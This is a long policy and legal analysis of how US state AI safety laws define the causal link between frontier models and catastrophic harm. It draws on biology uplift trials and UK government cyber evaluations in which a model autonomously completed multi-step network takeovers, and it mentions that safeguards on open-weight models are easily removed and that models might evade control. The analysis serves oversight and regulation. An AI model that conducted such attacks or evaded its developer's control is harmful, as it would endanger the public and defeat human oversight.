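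The rule also can't be met when a task is easy enough. Since 55 per cent of the internet group managed to grow cells, even a tutor that helped everyone succeed would have a ratio of only 1.8, which is too low. That is right as a matter of causation, because most of the people who succeeded would have managed without the tutor. Yet the tutor would give 45 people in every hundred a skill they would otherwise have lacked.

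Kozinski admitted that his rule would produce some unjust results, since people injured by a drug would lose if it had less than doubled the risk. He also allowed a smaller increase to count if other evidence showed that the plaintiff was at greater risk than average. In a case about a model, saved messages would often provide that evidence. The statistics would have mattered most where the attackers left no messages, for example because they had run an open-weight model on a computer they later destroyed.

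State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, and the rule has critics. In *Guarding the Gate to the Courthouse*, the law professor Lucinda Finley argued that federal judges had remade the rules of causation through their power to screen expert evidence.

The doubled-risk rule would have been a poor guide to whether a developer could release a model. If ten mass-casualty attacks a year would succeed without the model and fourteen would succeed with it, the model would probably not be the cause of any particular attack, but it would still add four a year. SB 1047 banned release when the risk was unreasonable, and a developer could hardly have defended four more such attacks a year by arguing that the model multiplied the risk by only 1.4.

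The capability assessment set an even lower bar. In the Bendectin case, most of the experts would testify only that the drug was "capable of causing" birth defects, and Kozinski held that this was not enough. The bill used similar words, requiring developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A developer might therefore have had to answer yes on evidence that would not have proved causation at trial.

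### From the laboratory to mass casualties

Even a ratio of ten on these tasks would not have shown that a model could materially enable a biological weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether novices could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves.

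The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She thinks the risk along this whole path is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

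The trial gives reason not to estimate a model's effect on a series of steps by multiplying its effects on each one. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three steps, multiplying would give a ratio of about 2.7 for all three, more than the doubling the state would need. But in the trial, the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical single task.

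Steps that a model does not help with do not change the ratio, but they can make the danger very small. Suppose that only one in a thousand people who succeed in the laboratory could also get the materials and release the weapon. Raising laboratory success from 10% to 14% would then add one attack for every 25,000 attempts. If an attack did happen, the ratio before a court would still be 1.4, but a developer deciding whether the risk was unreasonable would have had good reason to consider how few attacks the model was likely to add.

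The trial may also understate what models can do now. It used models from mid-2025, and 40 per cent of the participants who had them never uploaded a photograph for advice. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Better advice would probably have helped the trial's novices with the task they struggled with most, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

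SecureBio staff also question how reassuring the novices' failures are. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. If they are right, attacks are more likely than the completion rates suggest, but models are not necessarily more responsible for them, because people can learn basic skills in other ways.

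The trial did not include safety classifiers, which was realistic for open-weight models. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from several such models was cheap and easy.

### Models that attack by themselves

The best public evidence on cyberattacks instead measures what a model can do alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours.

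In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and this one averaged 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large in the newer version's favour would still appear nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system.

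These results bear directly on the bill's cyberattack clause, which covered a model "conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure. If a model takes over a network in 32 steps and no person chooses the steps, it has conducted the attack on any ordinary reading. This is true even if somebody told it to begin, because the clause did not require the model to act without supervision. Whether computer code counts as "precise instructions" would not matter, and the public-information exclusion would not apply, because the model carried out the attack rather than supplying information for it.

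A model that succeeded three times in ten would surely also have been "reasonably capable" of such an attack on a network like the one in the test. If anything, the figure understates the model's ability, because AISI found that performance was still improving when the model reached its computing limit.

The results are much weaker evidence about attacks on real infrastructure. The testers gave the model access to small, undefended networks where setting off an alarm had no consequences. With a 30 per cent chance of success each time, a criminal who could try three times would have a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but staff at a real power company might notice the first failure and shut him out. AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

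A simulation also cannot show that an attack would cause $500 million of damage. The losses from an attack on a water company would depend on how soon its engineers could switch to manual control, whom it supplied, and what a court counted as damage. An evaluator could estimate these things for a particular target, but would rely mostly on engineers and economists rather than on the model's test score.

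AISI's tests also had no comparison group. A gang with its own expert might have saved 20 hours by using the model, while a teenager working alone might never have managed the attack without it, and the ten attempts are consistent with both. This may not matter for the opening words of the definition, since a model that conducts an attack has caused the harm in the plainest sense. It would matter for the developer-conduct exclusion, because the developer could argue that the gang would have done the same damage without the model's release. A trial in which novices and professionals attacked the same network, with and without a model, would have been more useful for assessing that argument.

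### One developer's judgement in 2026

Under the bill, the developer would have had to decide what the test results meant. Anthropic has published such judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

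Anthropic had already said in June that its CB-2 judgement about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

SB 1047 did not distinguish between known and new weapons. Known nerve agents can kill hundreds of people, so the bill's threshold was nearer to CB-1 than to CB-2. A developer that thought its model could meaningfully help a beginner make one would have struggled to record that the model was not reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm. It could have argued that the help rested on public information, that a beginner's weapon would not cause mass casualties, or that it was only being cautious. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. That is not quite the same as finding that the model had them, but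 a prosecutor would still have quoted the sentence.

A finding that the model could materially enable a harm would not have prevented its release. Anthropic offers the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block dangerous biology requests, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions. The bill likewise distinguished what a model could do from the risk that remained after safeguards. To decide whether that risk was unreasonable, a court would have needed evidence about how often the safeguards failed and how well the company vetted users, neither of which the CB thresholds measure.

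The public-information exclusion more closely matches what Anthropic means by uplift. In an announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic described uplift as information or advice that attackers "couldn't have received from other sources". This includes advice, so it covers the coaching that the bill left in doubt. But it doesn't limit the other sources to those an ordinary person could use, which could make Anthropic's test easier to pass than the bill's.

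A company can also change its own thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz wrote that in May 2026 Anthropic had narrowed its CB-2 threshold from models that significantly help attackers to models that can substitute for scarce experts. He wrote that Anthropic described this as a clarification in its system card, but that it was a weakening. Under SB 1047, a developer could have rewritten its safety protocol but not the definition of critical harm. However, the bill did not define "materially", so a developer would have had some of the same freedom. It could have decided that only help equal to an expert's was material and tested for that.

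*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The judgement relied heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one automated test, so the result may understate the model's ability. They were also concerned that Anthropic reported no outside check of its conclusion.

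The bill would have helped with some of this. It required records detailed enough for others to repeat a test, and a judge deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have asked why it relied on three people for a question about mass murder. But the bill did not require outsiders to check the company's conclusion about whether its model was dangerous.

Anthropic's CB-1 judgement and the modest result in the biology trial are compatible. The models in the trial were about a year older than those Anthropic judged. The trial also measured an average across 77 beginners, while CB-1 concerns what a model could do for an individual, who might be much better than average at using it.

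### What a test could settle

Different parts of the bill's standard depended on testing to very different degrees.

| Part of the standard | What tests can show | What remains a legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Public-information exclusion | Whether people do better with a model than with public sources | Whether coaching is "information", and who is an ordinary person |
| "Materially enabled" | How much a model raises the success rate, and for whom | How large an increase is material |
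| "Conducting" a cyberattack | Whether a model can complete one by itself | Whether the target is critical infrastructure |
| Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Very little, except through models of particular attacks | How many victims are enough, and which losses count |
| "Unreasonable risk" | What the model can do, and how often its safeguards fail | How much risk is acceptable for the benefits |

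Better trials would have narrowed the factual part of the dispute. For biology, a trial that followed the bill's wording would have had three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and models below the bill's thresholds, and one with both of those and the covered model. The difference between the second and third groups' results would have been the best measure of what the covered model added to sources the bill counted as public.

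If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without the covered model, as in the internet group, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling. Showing that the ratio is above two would take more people. Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their work in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and two developers released new models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Waiting for such a trial before every release would have put a company far behind its competitors. Without one, the company would have had to rely on quicker tests and expert opinion.

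## What happened to the standard after the veto?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention the phrase "caused or materially enabled", the definition of critical harm or a developer's responsibility for a stranger's misuse. He objected mainly to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

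Newsom also complained that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, for instance whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The remark about basic functions comes closest to the critics' complaint about breadth, but narrower causal wording would not have addressed it. A developer whose covered model only summarised emails would still have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, no matter how strictly a court read "materially".

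Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill, agreeing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and rejecting the argument that the state had no role in national security risks. According to the Office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, since covering small but dangerous models would have widened the law and exempting basic functions would have narrowed it.

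On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. The new law changed developers' duties far more than it changed which models were covered. It kept the computing threshold and added only a revenue test for the heaviest duties, so it did very little about Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. The Legislature merely noted in its findings that smaller developers' models might need another law someday.

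### California's new definition

SB 53 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, this means a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster to which a developer will "materially contribute" by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

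1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, a guide to the law from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty and damage figures and these three kinds of conduct as alternatives. That makes the definition look much broader than it is, because the law requires both a disaster of that size and one of the three kinds of conduct.

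The causal wording is, if anything, looser than SB 1047's, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have happened anyway, but it is harder to say that it enabled one. If a group's own chemist is a week away from solving a problem and a model solves it first, the model has contributed something without giving the group any new ability. The difference may be small in practice if courts apply the substantial-factor test to both phrases. The Legislature again left "materially" undefined.

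The list of conduct narrows the definition more. "Expert-level assistance" sets a minimum quality of help, and SB 1047's weapons clause had no such minimum. Routine letters to a landlord would not qualify. A letter that tricked a supplier into shipping an essential chemical probably would not qualify either, because writing it doesn't take an expert. Advice on why a dangerous bacterium keeps dying would qualify if only a few dozen specialists know the answer.

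The change for cyberattacks is bigger. The model has to act with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that people direct falls outside the definition even if a model writes all the code and the losses reach $5 billion. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 would have covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text dropped assistance. That ended the argument over what counts as "precise instructions", but it also excluded attacks in which a skilled gang uses a model as a tool.

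SB 53 also has no open category of "other grave harms", and it names only a few crimes, whereas SB 1047 covered a large class. If a model acting alone burned down $2 billion of empty warehouses, the definition would not obviously apply, because arson is not on the list. The state would have to show that the model started the fires through a cyberattack or evaded somebody's control.

The figure of 50 people replaced the vague "mass casualties" of SB 1047. The committee's July draft had set the number at 100, so the final version was broader in this respect. The July draft also used "dangerous capability", similar to the "hazardous capability" of early 2024, and it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text counts only a single incident. Thousands of linked thefts by a model could have met the July definition, but would be hard to fit under the final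 one unless a court treated them as one incident.

### How the exclusions changed

The exclusion for public information now applies only if the information is available "in a substantially similar form" from a public source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can no longer claim it by citing a small model that gives the same answer.

The exclusion became wider in another way, because the Legislature dropped the "ordinary person" test. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that an ordinary person could not reasonably get a method printed in a journal that only a few specialists read. Under SB 53, the exclusion covers a model that repeats that method. It does not cover a model that combines twenty such papers into a working plan, since no public source contains the plan in a similar form. Evaluators should find this easier to apply, because they can compare a model's answer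 with published texts instead of deciding what an ordinary person could have found. Web pages that a foundation model wrote still seem to count as public sources, which was already a problem under SB 1047.

The combined-software exclusion now depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm, rather than on whether it contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm, as in SB 1047. This change resolves how the exclusion applies to a model that attacks through an ordinary web browser. It also makes the exclusion nearly redundant, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

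SB 53 has no separate developer-conduct exclusion, because its definition already refers to the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model. It adds an exclusion for lawful federal government activity, so a lawful military cyber operation would not count.

### What the words now trigger

SB 53 does not contain SB 1047's ban on release. A company could publish an assessment that its new model posed a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day, as long as it followed its own published safety framework.

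That framework is a large developer's main duty. It describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The company also publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

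The company therefore largely decides how much help from a model is material. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This rule would apply to Anthropic's narrowing of its CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons if that change was material. The law also prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

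A large developer that fails to publish or report required information, misleads the public or violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that an earlier version had allowed $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report serious incidents but would not face this fine for failing to.

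A dispute about causation could still reach a court through SB 53's reporting duty, which gives developers 15 days to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". In the earlier example, a cult kills 300 people with a chemical weapon after a model corrects its failed batches. If the developer believed that its model had not materially contributed and did not report the deaths, the Attorney General would have to prove that the model had contributed, much as under SB 1047. But the penalty would be a fine of at most $1 million for the missing report, with no damages for the deaths. The victims' families could still sue for negligence, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, and the court would apply ordinary tort law instead of the new definition.

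The definition also helps determine which employees the law protects. A developer may not punish a safety employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Here a broad reading of "materially contribute" protects more whistleblowers without making the company liable for anyone's attack.

### New York tried a much stricter link

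New York's legislature used SB 1047's phrase when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a large developer had "caused or materially enabled" by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The text had no exclusion for public information.

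The New York bill did have a rule for harm inflicted by another person, which SB 1047 had mostly left to tort law. In an earlier print, published by the New York State Senate, such harm counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". That test resembles California's "significantly more difficult" comparison from spring 2024. Cutting the time needed to make a nerve agent from two years to three months would surely have met the New York test.

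The version that passed was far more demanding. Harm by an "intervening human actor" did not count unless all of the following were true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

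The second condition might have left the weapons clause with no practical effect. Any developer can foresee that a terrorist may try to misuse a chatbot, but few people would call a massacre a probable consequence of releasing one. A court could have read "probable" more loosely, to mean the kind of result one would naturally expect, but the plainer reading would have favored the developer. The question under California tort law, by contrast, is whether a crime of that type was foreseeable.

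The third condition made the definition of harm depend partly on the developer's precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz had read a similar condition into SB 1047 without support from the text, but New York stated it explicitly. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide reverses the condition, describing harm that could not have been "reasonably prevented". The guide is right, though, that SB 53 has none of these qualifiers and so has a broader trigger.

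The bill attached heavy duties to this narrow definition. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

This version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that she did so on condition that lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

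The amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the entire earlier text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusions. It dropped "caused or materially enabled" and the definition's rule about an intervening human. It also replaced the ban on deployment with duties to publish frameworks and reports and not to mislead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million, with enforcement starting in January 2027. New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

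### Illinois, and a bill that turned the phrase around

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text uses "materially contribute" and the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

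Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* advises that a developer covered in either of the other states will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. A ruling on "materially contribute" in one of the three states would not bind courts in the others, but lawyers would certainly cite it.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses the older phrase for nearly the opposite purpose, to protect developers from liability. It would define critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in property, "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model". The harm would have to come through a weapon of the same four kinds or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.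 A developer would be protected from liability for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report.

SB 3444 reverses the two sides' interests. A developer would have wanted a court to read "materially enabled" narrowly under SB 1047, but would want a broad reading under SB 3444, because more harms would then fall within the shield. To win an ordinary negligence case, injured people have to prove that the developer's conduct was a cause of their injuries, and much of their evidence would also show that the model had materially enabled the attack, which would help the developer claim the shield. The shield would begin only at 100 victims, so a careless but not reckless developer could be sued if its model helped to poison 99 people, but might owe the victims nothing if the model helped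 to poison 100.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with these later measures.

| Law or bill | Causal words | Threshold | Main exclusions or limits | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties or $500 million, depending on the harm | Public information, combined software, developer conduct | Duty of care, release ban, damages, and fines tied to the cost of computing |
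| California SB 53, 2025 | "Materially contribute" | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Information public in similar form, lawful federal activity, combined software | Publication and reporting, with fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | "Caused or materially enabled" | 100 people or $1 billion | Three conditions for harm by another person | Deployment ban, with fines up to $10 million, then $30 million |
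| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | "Materially contribute" | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Publication and reporting, with fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | "Materially contribute" | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Definition "virtually identical" to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | Published safety frameworks |
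| Illinois SB 3444, a bill | "Caused or materially enabled" | 100 people or $1 billion | No shield for intentional or reckless harm | Protection from liability |

### Better wording or lighter duties?

SB 53's wording addresses part of the complaint that SB 1047 could reach almost any use of a model. The hacker in Dean Ball's example, who used a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, is clearly outside SB 53 because he ran the cyberattack himself. SB 53 covers help with weapons only if it is expert-level, which excludes most trivial help. It also drops SB 1047's open category of harms, which could have been interpreted broadly.

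In SB 53, legislators replaced "caused or materially enabled" with "materially contribute", which is also undefined and arguably looser. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, as SB 1047 would have required. If a later legislature attached a release ban or damages to "materially contribute", developers could again raise most of their old questions about rival models, hired experts and attacks that would have happened anyway.

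Those questions matter less now because a company could owe much less. In the earlier example of a service for toxicologists that earned $300,000 a year, the expected cost of a broad reading under SB 1047 was $500,000 a year. Replacing the $500 million in damages with a single $1 million fine reduces that expected cost to $1,000 a year. The company would keep the service open unless it was worried about ordinary negligence claims, which it would have faced without either law.

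New York's experience also suggests that the breadth of the causal link was not the main obstacle. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had the strictest causal test of any of these measures, along with a deployment ban and large fines. Governor Hochul and the legislature gave up all three and agreed on looser causal wording and lighter duties. However, this is only one case, and Hochul had an obvious reason to want the same definition as California, whatever its merits.

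In September 2025 the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 despite its lighter duties, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further amendments. The committee warned that some groups might not have taken into account changes made a few days earlier. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only measured support, backed SB 53.

### Who will explain the words?

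No California official is specifically responsible for explaining what "materially contribute" means. The Department of Technology is to recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, but this task does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, so companies cannot rely on private lawsuits to settle the meaning.

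According to AGORA's text of the law, the first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due before January 2027. They will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the incident reports behind them are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore never learn how a particular company decided whether its model had contributed to a disaster.

New York may clarify sooner what counts as a material contribution. Its amended law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and includes a section on rulemaking authority, which the state might use to define the term. The office's yearly reports begin in January 2028. Neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its law until January 2027, so their courts have not had a chance to interpret the new definition.
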